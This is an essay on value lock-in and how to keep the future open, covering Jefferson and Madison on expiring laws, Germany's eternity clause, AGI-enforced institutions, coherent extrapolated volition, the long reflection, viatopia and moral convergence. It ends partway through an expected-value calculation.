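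Jefferson thought that letting later people repeal laws they dislike was no substitute for having laws expire. The people cannot all assemble, some have more representation than others, and factions and bribes corrupt legislatures, so a law can survive even when most people want it gone. If laws expire unless renewed, a law's supporters have to get it renewed.

The figure of 19 years depends on how fast people die. If uploaded minds with good back-ups died at a rate of 0.1% a year, half of those alive when a decision was made would still be alive 690 years later. If nobody died, the first generation's laws would never expire under Jefferson's rule, even if later arrivals outnumbered it a hundred to one.

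Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, replied the following February that the idea was great but not altogether suited to human affairs. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would never gain the respect that old institutions have, and it might expire before anyone had agreed on a new one. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse too, and property would lose value as the date approached. Madison also thought that the living own the earth only in its natural state, and that they owe something in return if they use improvements the dead made. A debt that pays for repelling an invasion benefits people born later, so it is fair to ask them to help repay it.

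Madison preferred to assume that people consent to an old law unless they object. He pointed out that majority rule depends on this assumption, since otherwise everyone who came of age would have to accept majority rule before a majority could bind them. Assuming consent is reasonable only if people are able to object, and minds designed to approve of the law could not object to it.

Whether a law lapses or lasts matters most where a loss would be permanent. Suppose the people at the start of the mind-copying story protect the human population with a law that lapses every 19 years unless it is renewed, and each renewal has a 95% chance of passing. The law would come up for renewal 15 times in three hundred years, and the chance of it passing all 15 times would be 46%. A single lapse would permit steps that nobody could reverse, though the lapse itself would not end humanity. Jefferson's rule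 suits debts, which become more burdensome the longer they last. Madison's arrangement seems better for a safeguard against extinction, provided that repeal is a real possibility.

### Principles that nobody may amend

Some constitutions forbid the repeal of certain principles. Under article 79 of the *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2012), two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat can change most of the text. Article 79(3) bars any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' role in making federal laws, or the principles in articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, explained this "eternity clause" in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), on a European Union treaty, as a response to the experience of liberal democracies eroding slowly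 or collapsing suddenly.

Even the eternity clause could end lawfully. It binds parliament and every other body that gets its power from the Basic Law, but article 146 confirms the people's right to adopt a new constitution. The Bundesverfassungsgericht said it did not need to decide whether the universality of dignity, freedom and equality would make them binding on the people even then. Kommers writes in *The Basic Law* that the drafters chose that modest name in 1949 because they meant the document to be provisional, lasting only until a reunited Germany freely adopted its own constitution. Germany reunited in 1990 but kept the Basic Law, including the eternity clause.

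A coup or conquest could also end the clause unlawfully, and judges could end it less visibly by interpreting "democracy" in a way its drafters would not recognise. The clause lasts only as long as enough people are willing to enforce it in roughly its original sense.

### Institutions that do not die

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that machines could make frozen values last far longer. Past regimes have fallen to foreign armies and rebellions, or changed when their leaders aged and died. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual work that people do, could staff an institution with none of these weaknesses. The paper concludes that it would then be feasible to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though it does not predict that anyone will do so.

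| Step | How it would work | What it needs | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the values | Preserve a whole mind that can judge new cases | A way to give a machine the values its makers intend | A machine that had the wrong values from the start |
| Copy them | Correct digital errors and keep copies in many places | Copies that do not all fail together | A worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction |
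| Check successors | Compare working AIs with a fresh copy of the original | An original that can understand new situations | A flaw that all the copies share |
| Defend the institution | Use loyal machines to prevent rivals from arming | Economic and military dominance at the outset | Stronger aliens, or the end of usable energy |

Later judges have to decide what a written rule means in cases that nobody foresaw. Storing a mind would avoid this problem, because people could ask an uploaded founder, or a machine built to share the founder's values. Engineers do not yet know how to give machines exactly the values they intend. If they never learn but keep building more powerful machines, Finnveden and his co-authors expect that machines with unintended values could end up in charge, so a failed attempt to preserve values this way might not return us to ordinary politics.

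Copying values is the easiest step in freezing them. Suppose an institution keeps its values at ten sites, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction in any year, and rebuilds lost sites from the survivors. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10³⁰. But that figure is so low mainly because it assumes independence. If a disaster that destroys every site at once has a one-in-a-million chance each year, the chance of at least one in a million years is about 63%, however many sites there are.

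The third step is harder, because machines that do useful work have to learn, and learning could change what they care about. The institution could start up an unaltered copy of the original mind and ask it to judge a difficult case. It could also brief several copies differently, let them argue, and take a majority vote. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, a majority of eleven copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000.

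Voting does not help if all the copies make the same mistake. Suppose an institution exists to create happiness, and someone produces a persuasive but false argument that a cheaper kind of machine is twice as happy. If every copy finds the argument convincing, they may fill the institution's territory with machines that feel nothing, while believing they are still doing what its founders wanted.

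An institution could protect its values by refusing to let its machines consider such arguments. In the extreme, it would have to halt philosophy, and then technology and social change, so that no situation arose that the founders' values did not clearly cover. The loss would be enormous, because people would have no chance to find out that the founders were wrong, and a civilisation that stopped inventing too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. If an institution allowed philosophy to continue, its values might change. But if moral realism is true, or if careful thinkers tend to agree eventually for some other reason, institutions that did a lot of philosophy might all arrive at much the same values, wherever they started.

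Defending a dominant institution would also restrict the people living under it. The institution could survive a volcanic winter by using energy that does not depend on sunlight, and it could spread to other planets. But to stay dominant, it would have to monitor everyone else closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, creating a rival power or settling space beyond its reach. Residents might never notice any other restriction, but they could not move outside the institution's control.

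### Freezing too early

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued against freezing values soon. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, quote his view that the values of a group tend to show "early plasticity, later rigidity". Christians could once have come to accept or reject infanticide, for example, but after they settled on an answer, it hardly changed for more than a thousand years. If the whole world's values are still in the early stage, freezing them now would preserve our mistakes, just as freezing them in the days of slavery would have preserved the acceptance of slavery.

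MacAskill therefore wanted as much moral progress as possible before anything becomes permanent. He favoured free speech, political experiments and even international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. He compared these population rules to antitrust laws. He admitted that his approach leads to a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in.

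A reasonable argument for freezing values now is that a fascist regime may take over if we leave the future open. Whether to wait depends on how likely that is. Suppose a future under good values is worth 100, a future under badly mistaken values is worth 10, and there is a 30% chance that a government's values are badly mistaken. Freezing them now has an expected value of 73. Waiting a century would reduce the chance of a bad mistake to 10%, but a worse regime might seize power in the meantime and leave a future worth 10. If the risk of a takeover is 10%, waiting is worth about 83. If it is 25%, waiting is worth about 71, so freezing is better. The two options are equal at a risk of about 22%.

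However, most governments will put the chance that they are badly mistaken far below 30%. A fascist government can do the same calculation, and will be at least as sure of itself. So even if an early freeze could be justified in principle, I would be very suspicious of any government that claimed to have justified one.

### How a temporary hold becomes permanent

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that events other than extinction can have lasting effects on the future, contrary to the view that such effects eventually fade. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, by about a third. Most of that reduction would come from events other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is a personal estimate, not derived from a model.

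Our part of space might also be settled even if humans went extinct. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at around 50%. On those figures, the chance that it would stay empty after such an extinction is at most about a quarter, so preventing extinction would mostly affect who lives there.

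His list of mechanisms starts with an AI that enforces a constitution and regularly consults its original self. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Long life could have a similar effect. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. Rulers could also design citizens who approve of them, and would then not need to spy on anyone. A believer might edit her own mind so that no evidence could shake her faith, perhaps because her neighbours expected it.

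Settling space could make an accidental distribution of power permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first can keep them. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours could send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. Letting the first to arrive keep each system would favour whoever was strongest at the time, while auctioning the systems would favour the richest.

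A government doesn't need to secure a million years of rule all at once. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold on for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough. If each stage carries a 10% risk, the leaders have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which is a little over 10,000 years, but they are certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, they have an 81% chance of never falling. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, this requires the risk per year to drop by three-quarters from one stage to the next. No human government has sustained anything like that for long, but none has had machines to help it do so.

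In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objected that MacAskill had treated two different processes as one. In the first, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids anyone to depart from its values. In the second, long competition in a stable world makes the fittest values the most common, without anyone taking over. Hanson doubted that the first would happen unless a single AI suddenly became more capable than everyone else combined, which he thought unlikely. He also noted that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last for centuries, yet their values change a great deal, and software decays even though nothing in it ages.

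These examples don't fully answer the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. A city changes partly because new people run it, and those people can't wake the founders to ask whether they approve. Hanson's examples do show that living a long time isn't enough to keep values fixed, and that checking for approval would have to work.

Hanson's point about remedies is stronger. A world body that could limit competition between countries, or delay irreversible changes while people reflected, might freeze its own values, as Bostrom's singleton might. Hanson complained that MacAskill had not considered this. MacAskill's later essay does treat a worldwide concentration of power as a danger, partly because a dictator never has to answer an opposing argument. But it remains difficult to prevent both unchecked competition and frozen values, because an authority strong enough to restrain competition might also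 be strong enough to keep its power indefinitely.

### Which values would get frozen

Persson and Savulescu accept that values could lock in but doubt that concern for future generations would, though people who worry about the distant future might hope to freeze that value and leave the rest open. Most people care mainly about themselves, their families and the next few years. Even MacAskill took a long time to accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Persson and Savulescu conclude that longtermism could not become the world's leading ideal unless people first became less partial, through moral enhancement that might include changes to human biology.

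This assumes that a value must be popular before it can lock in. If machines enforced values, the few people who controlled the machines could freeze a value that hardly anyone else held. Persson and Savulescu's doubt applies better to a freeze that the world freely agrees to. Their remedy also raises the problem that Lewis described, because somebody would have to decide what counts as a moral improvement and change everyone else's motives to match.

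Their other argument, that harming people is much easier than helping them, makes any freeze look riskier. A driver could kill a crowd of strangers on any afternoon, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save that many. Mistakes and side effects are therefore more likely to do harm than good, even if nobody wants harm for its own sake. Values fixed for a million years would have many side effects that the people who fixed them never foresaw, and nobody would be free to change the values in response.

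Persson and Savulescu also find a weakness in MacAskill's paradox. If people lock in tolerance, intolerant movements can grow under its protection until they are strong enough to abolish it. The eternity clause is one answer, since it stops a large majority from voting to end democracy, but it would not stop a movement that ignored the constitution.

### A freeze nobody intends

Values could also become fixed without a dictator or a treaty. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a feedback loop between language models and their users. Suppose Ann tells a chatbot what she thinks, the chatbot's makers train it on what users like Ann say, and it then repeats her opinion to her. If Ann takes the chatbot for an independent source, she becomes more confident although she has learned nothing. The makers then train the chatbot on her more confident statements.

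Their mathematical model has one machine and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements, reports a belief to the machine, and hears back the machine's combined estimate. The machine gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the machine's a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If

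*(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1*

the group is certain to settle on a false answer, even though accurate evidence keeps arriving. Below that threshold everyone reaches the truth. With a hundred people, weights of just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross it. The result assumes that nobody corrects for the echo and that the machine has no evidence of its own, so it probably exaggerates the danger. People also tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

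Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a hundred copies of a small language model played people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. Each consulted an "authority" that had formed its view by reading all of theirs. On all four, opinions were varied at first but ended up bunched near one end of the scale. Language models told to trust an authority may be far easier to sway than people, so the simulation mainly shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language.

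The evidence about real people is weaker. It comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could examine. They also followed the most active 1% of users and tested for the same effect in six ways. All six results pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

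People's messages to a chatbot are only indirect evidence of their values, and something else may have changed around the time of the updates. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments. If the loop is real, people inside it would find its effects hard to notice, because everyone would seem to be agreeing independently. A society that took this agreement as a sign of moral progress might then deliberately lock in the shared values.

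### Protecting a choice without making it

MacAskill's case against freezing values still allows for preserving things. Persson and Savulescu quote him as observing that if we keep something and later decide it was not worth keeping, we can change our minds, but if we let it be destroyed, "we can't ever get it back". That supports keeping a human population alive in the mind-copying story, but not a permanent ban on ending it, because a ban would prevent people from changing their minds later.

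One way to tell whether a rule protects later choices or makes them in advance is to ask whether people could use it to reach a conclusion its authors would have hated. Under a law that guarantees free debate and honest elections, people could vote for a religion the authors despised or abolish an industry they loved. They could not replace the authors' own religion if an AI enforced it forever, however long they thought about it.

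Germany's eternity clause mostly protects choice, because Germans can change nearly all their policies under it. It does fix some things that later Germans might have good reasons to give up, including the division of the country into states. Its ban on amendments that end democracy also limits what a majority can do today, but without that ban one majority could take the choice away from all later ones.

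A rule meant to protect future choices can end up determining them. MacAskill warns that a world that initially commits to only a few minimal norms might end up with a much more thorough lock-in. Suppose the uploaded minds must hold a free debate every century about whether to keep biological humans, and an AI has the job of excluding manipulation. If the AI comes to treat every argument for ending the human population as manipulative, the debates will continue but always conclude that the humans should be kept. The minds would need a way to overrule the AI, which manipulators could then try to exploit.

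## Letting values change within limits

Holding a debate about values every century does little good if one machine decides which arguments people may hear. Three proposals for guided change try to avoid that kind of failure. Coherent extrapolated volition would have a machine predict what people would want after much more thought, and act where they would agree. In a long reflection, people would do the thinking themselves before taking any irreversible step. Viatopia is a state of society that keeps many good futures within reach, so nobody has to choose between them yet.

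### Predicting what people would want

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. It proposes that a superintelligent machine should act on the volition of humanity as a whole.

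The machine would start by modeling the minds of people now alive as well as it could. It would then predict how their wishes would change under four conditions.

1. They know more. Fred would then ask for box B.
2. They think faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded he would be horrified by his plan, so the machine would not count it.
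4. They have grown up further together. People change one another's minds, so the machine could not treat each person as if he had done all his thinking alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky named three things that make such predictions less useful. Spread is uncertainty about which of several things Fred would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if he wasn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to him. He might agree at once, need years of education first, or never understand it.

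The machine would act only where people's predicted wishes strongly agreed. It would consider how strong and clear the preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a firm and clear preference of 10% of people could outweigh a mild, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but if each member of the minority cared seven times as much, the minority's total would be 70 and the majority's 60. Where the future depended on decisions people had not yet made, the machine would leave their options open.

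Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

By that rule, a determined minority might save biological humans in the mind-copying story even if most people were predicted not to care about them. But nobody in the story destroys anyone, so to keep biological humans from dying out, the machine would have to stop people from copying themselves or persuade some of them to have children. It is unclear whether that would count as preventing something or as steering everybody towards a particular future.

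Yudkowsky included two safeguards. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the machine would call a programmer or shut down, so that the project would "fail visibly and safely". If people's predicted wishes favoured a different system, such as a legislature or a constitution, the machine would replace itself. He wanted this because he did not trust any programmer, himself included, to write the right moral principles on the first attempt.

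The main weakness is that nobody could check the most important predictions. Yudkowsky thought that a human friend should give way if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at this kind of prediction and too fond of interfering for others' own good. He expected different precautions to suit a machine. Yet the machine is most useful where it goes beyond what people now accept, since where they already agree, someone could just ask them.

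The proposal also starts only from humans, so animals and later minds would count only as far as the predicted humans cared about them. Bostrom has warned that the result might be ungenerous to both.

### Thinking before acting

The philosopher Toby Ord and MacAskill want living people to do the thinking. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill describes how this might go. People would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then build a society that keeps as many options open as possible. Perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable before settling other star systems. If they agreed, civilisation would have a goal that most value systems could support. If they did not, they might compromise by devoting one part of the universe to art and ordinary flourishing and another to pure bliss.

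Security has to come early because the debate would last so long. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* cites Ord's estimate that the risk of extinction was one in a hundred in the twentieth century and is one in six in the twenty-first. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million.

Compared with the time available, 10,000 years is short. As a share of a billion years, it is roughly equal to seven hours in an eighty-year life, which is less time than most people spend choosing a career. Ord thinks the reflection should ideally last thousands of years. He has calculated that people could wait up to millions of years before the delay lost them an appreciable share of what the future could hold.

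MacAskill would let AI systems supply arguments and suggest new experiences, but he wants people to make the moral judgements, at least until they gradually learn to delegate some of them. He thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient machines to work out what is right and then do it, though he is sympathetic to moral realism.

People may need to correct their own flaws more than they need extra time, however. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, do not realise how bad they are, are easy to manipulate, and care more about status than they admit. Dai wants a long process of correcting these flaws before anyone builds extremely powerful technology, and accepts that it may fail. On this view, people cannot make themselves secure first and reflect afterwards, because their flaws could send the reflection off course early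 or make them overconfident enough to end it too soon.

Ord replied in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he sees correcting human flaws as part of the long reflection. He would still deal with the most urgent dangers first, and he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He is optimistic because humanity has made so much moral progress over three thousand years, during which few people were free to think about such things. But that record is weaker evidence than it seems, because every age tends to see its own values as an improvement, and people who have fallen into a trap may also take it for progress.

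### Whether a long reflection would need a world government

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argued that a long reflection would require far more control than its supporters realise. People's small choices tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take a much stronger and more intrusive authority than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever.

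Ord calls this a straw man. He and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people had found a safe way to take them or shown that the risk was unavoidable. They did not propose to ban all new technology until the reflection was over. Ord would mostly let philosophy, politics, religion and civil society carry on as they have for thousands of years, without a formal structure, which might itself trap people.

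This reply removes most of the interference with daily life, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about small choices. In the mind-copying story, humans disappear through billions of private decisions, none of which looks radical. If people could make those decisions freely during the reflection, their choices could settle the question while it was still being debated. Restricting those choices would require some authority to decide who may copy their own mind.

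Even a short list of forbidden steps needs worldwide enforcement. If ten groups can build superintelligence and each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of breaking the ban, the chance that all ten keep to it is about 97% over 300 years but only 37% over 10,000 years. A long delay may therefore require a great deal of policing even if almost nothing is lost by waiting, which is a good reason to prefer a shorter period of reflection that can be renewed.

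A pause could also damage the thinking it is supposed to protect. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. New tools sometimes raise moral questions that nobody would otherwise have asked, as mechanical ventilators did about death. Restricting only a few technologies would reduce this harm, though those might be the ones people would learn the most from.

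### Keeping good futures within reach

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), by MacAskill, describes a more general aim. Viatopia is an intermediate stage in which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody in it yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will help.

MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but many past utopias look horrifying to later readers. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this is not enough when many huge problems arrive together, because it gives people no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

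MacAskill describes what viatopia would contain by adapting John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Similar all-purpose goods for a society include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society steer its future, including open options, people able and willing to reflect on their values, and debates that better arguments tend to win. These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional and counts the long reflection as one possible version of viatopia.

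It would be hard to tell whether a society had reached viatopia, because that means being "on track" for a near-best future, and the concept is meant for people who do not know what that future is. The goods on the list can also conflict. New technology can make catastrophe more likely, and stability would protect institutions with hidden faults as well as good ones. Whoever balances these goods will make some of the choices that MacAskill wants to postpone.

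| Proposal | What goes in | How it works | What comes out | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The minds of people now alive | A machine predicts their wishes after much more thought | Action where those wishes agree | A wrong prediction that nobody can check |
| Long reflection | Living people's beliefs, arguments and discoveries | People debate and put radical steps on hold | A shared goal or a compromise | Enforcement that breaks down, or that nobody can end |
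| Viatopia | Goods that help with almost any aim | People build good institutions and keep options open | A society able to choose well later | No reliable test of whether society is on track |

### Many possible idealised selves

All three proposals rely to some extent on the idea that people would choose better if they knew more and reasoned better. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examined the theory that something is valuable for you if an idealised version of you would value it. He doubted that there is just one such version.

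Joe Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of tiny machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. Galaxy Joe says that this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that nobody with an ordinary brain could understand its appeal. Carlsmith would be inclined to create a world of happy puppies instead, which Galaxy Joe considers a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether his enlarged self has discovered something precious or simply become an alien.

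The path someone takes can matter too. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or errors of logic, yet turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learned this would have to decide whether her idealised self should read it. She now thinks the novel would corrupt her, but after reading it she would think it had corrected her values. Even if she eventually read every book, the order might affect which values she ended up with.

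She could use whatever method of idealisation she now endorses, but she may be torn between several, and her present opinion about methods could be as mistaken as her other opinions. If she instead uses the method that her idealised self would choose, she needs to know which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who disagree about the best voting system to settle the matter by using the best voting system. It does not help much if using a method would lead her to endorse it, because a thorough brainwashing would also lead her to endorse brainwashing.

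Carlsmith responds to these problems by expecting less of idealised selves. They may disagree about much and still agree that some choices are bad. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers a person can consult and sometimes overrule. That fits Yudkowsky's view that distant future selves should find it easier to warn us off a mistake than to direct us towards a goal we cannot understand. This reasoning supports using idealised values to rule out some futures much more than using them to pick the best one.

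### Whether careful thinkers would agree

A long reflection would be much easier to end if most people came to share the same values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that they probably would not, even with superintelligent advisers and plenty of time.

People agree more now than they would if they could get exactly what they wanted. Almost everyone favours health, because it helps with nearly any other aim. But suppose one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure, and another thinks it consists of getting what you want. With unlimited technology, the first might choose a state of bliss in which people have hardly any desires left, which the second would regard as a great loss.

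People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so those who roughly agree now could disagree widely after more of it. Forethought compares them to two walkers who set out from the same spot in directions one degree apart. The walkers will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing makes people's views converge. If moral realism is true, something might, but people could also find the correct morality so strange that they ignored it. Without convergence, even two utilitarians who want to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain should have them.

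Many people may not want to follow their more reflective selves. Even if you suspected that after countless years of thought you would no longer see a reason to favour your partner's interests over a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

Some agreement is also less impressive than it looks because people reached it under pressure. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If people in a long reflection depended on one another for trade and protection, they too might converge because they feared losing these by disagreeing. Anyone judging their agreement would need to know what would have happened to those who held out.

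### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree can still make deals. Forethought imagines one group that wants a pleasant, familiar kind of world and another that wants as much well-being as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other reachable galaxies, each can get nearly everything it wants.

Groups can also share resources instead of dividing them. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each controls half the resources. On its own, each could achieve 50% of what it wants. Together they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise, and each might achieve 90%. This works less well for groups that want different versions of the same thing. For example, two religions that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

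Trade offers a solution to the mind-copying story that requires little sacrifice. The Milky Way has roughly a hundred billion stars. People who care about biological humans might be satisfied with one of them, and the uploaded minds could have the rest. But a group that can take what it wants has little reason to trade for it, so humans would do best to make the agreement while they still have something to bargain with. They would also need a way to enforce it later. Forethought thinks that superintelligence might make contracts much harder to break.

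The same ability to make binding commitments could make threats much worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob may think the world would be better without Alice, whether or not he gives in. On views that count suffering more heavily than happiness, a few threats, if carried out, could outweigh most of the good in the future.

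Trade also fails if too few people take part, because a handful of rulers would be unlikely to include anyone with the best values. And a majority could ban things that only a minority cares about. Even so, the prospect of trade seems to justify some optimism. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he now puts it at 5% to 10%.

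### People who do not want open minds

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that if some values are going to guide the future permanently, they should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". He thought removing the risk of lock-in would be even better. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objected that many people do not share those values, and that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating people who are closed-minded and wary of moral experiments. He argued that MacAskill and his allies were presuming to legislate for humanity, at least in part, without authority from living or future people.

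Schliesser borrows an idea from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks people's basic interest is less in choosing their own ends than in not having to serve ends they find repugnant. Someone who believes that redesigning children is wicked will not be reassured to learn that the option remains open, and may feel that her society is making her an accomplice. Schliesser expects such indignation to lead to political resistance.

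One reply is that a process can keep minds free without requiring every mind to be open. A monastery could refuse to discuss its doctrines for a thousand years, as long as its members could leave and it did not try to stop outsiders from thinking. Mutual tolerance of this kind would address many of Schliesser's concerns. But it is not neutral either, since parents who believe that hearing the wrong arguments could damn their children will object to any rule that lets the children hear them. A better defence than neutrality is the moral argument that tolerance burdens these parents less than their own rule would burden everybody else, though they may reject it.

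Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) also gives a reason not to put one authority in charge of protecting debate. China's Hundred Schools of Thought flourished during the Warring States period, and Renaissance Italy was also both inventive and violent. Schliesser thinks the absence of empire helps different values flourish, though he does not claim that political division is enough by itself. If he is right, a world government that made a long reflection safe might also reduce the range of values considered in it. That would not be a reason to welcome war. Many independent communities under a treaty that banned only a few weapons and irreversible acts might get most of the variety with much less bloodshed.

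### What every process has to fix

Someone has to choose the process that will make later choices. Yudkowsky acknowledged that programmers would pick the starting point for coherent extrapolated volition, and that different starting points might lead to different stable results. He had wanted the machine to find something like a compromise between people's predicted wishes. Within two days of writing his essay, he noticed a version of the same problem in that plan, because a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if people must compromise about removing it. He decided that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the rules entirely, which avoids one kind of lock-in but removes some of the minority's protection.

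The long reflection and viatopia both face the difficulty that someone must decide which steps are too radical to allow, who takes part, and when the debate is over. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* pointed out that a slow, pluralistic process is "just another reflection process" and could also lead to values that our idealised selves would hate.

The result of even a fair vote can depend on a decision somebody made beforehand. Suppose three equally large groups rank three of the test futures differently.

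| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Humans much like us | Altered descendants | Conscious machines |
| B | Altered descendants | Conscious machines | Humans much like us |
| C | Conscious machines | Humans much like us | Altered descendants |

Two-thirds of the voters prefer humans to altered descendants, two-thirds prefer altered descendants to machines, and two-thirds prefer machines to humans. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner without changing any votes. If the first vote is between humans and altered descendants, humans win and then lose to machines. If it is between altered descendants and machines, altered descendants win and then lose to humans. If it is between machines and humans, machines win and then lose to altered descendants.

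Locking in a procedure is still usually safer than locking in an outcome, because people who discover that the order was unfair can change it and vote again. They can do so only if the losing side still exists, its members can complain, and nobody has made the first result irreversible. A process for correcting mistakes cannot work without survival, dissent and reversibility, so they are not just more values for people to argue about.

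Survival in this sense does not always mean human survival, since other minds could carry on a debate. But if the debate is about whether humans should continue, letting them die out would settle it. That gives people a reason to keep a human population going until the debate is over, even if they do not think humans have any special worth.

Forethought notes that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups who protested on their own behalf. Chickens cannot protest, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain about serving us. So besides free speech, a process for changing values needs people whose job is to speak for those who cannot object, and those advocates need real access to the evidence.

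Reversibility is the hardest of the three to secure. Some irreversible change happens whatever people do, and delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies while waiting for a cure. A sensible rule would therefore allow some permanent steps, but require stronger evidence and wider agreement the more a step would limit later people's choices.

These minimums may still not be enough. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that people exaggerate the value of leaving decisions to the future. If wise and compassionate people are in charge later, they will avoid most terrible outcomes. The greater danger, in his view, is that events will pass a point of no return and such people will never get control. This is a good argument for adding some direct protection against vast suffering, which few value systems would want.

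Later people might want to drop the minimums. They could do so legitimately if they kept protecting dissent and survival while they decided, and waited long enough to notice a mistake. This procedure does not end the regress by proving that the rules are correct. Carlsmith thinks that, for an anti-realist, reflection eventually leads to a choice that no further standard can settle. The people who choose the first rules can at best leave others a way to undo that choice.

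### Comparing a freeze, open change and a limit

A simple calculation shows how much a limit could be worth. Suppose that freezing today's values would lead to a future worth 60. Leaving values free to change leads to a future worth 100 with probability *p*, and otherwise to one worth 20. The expected value of open change is

*100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p*

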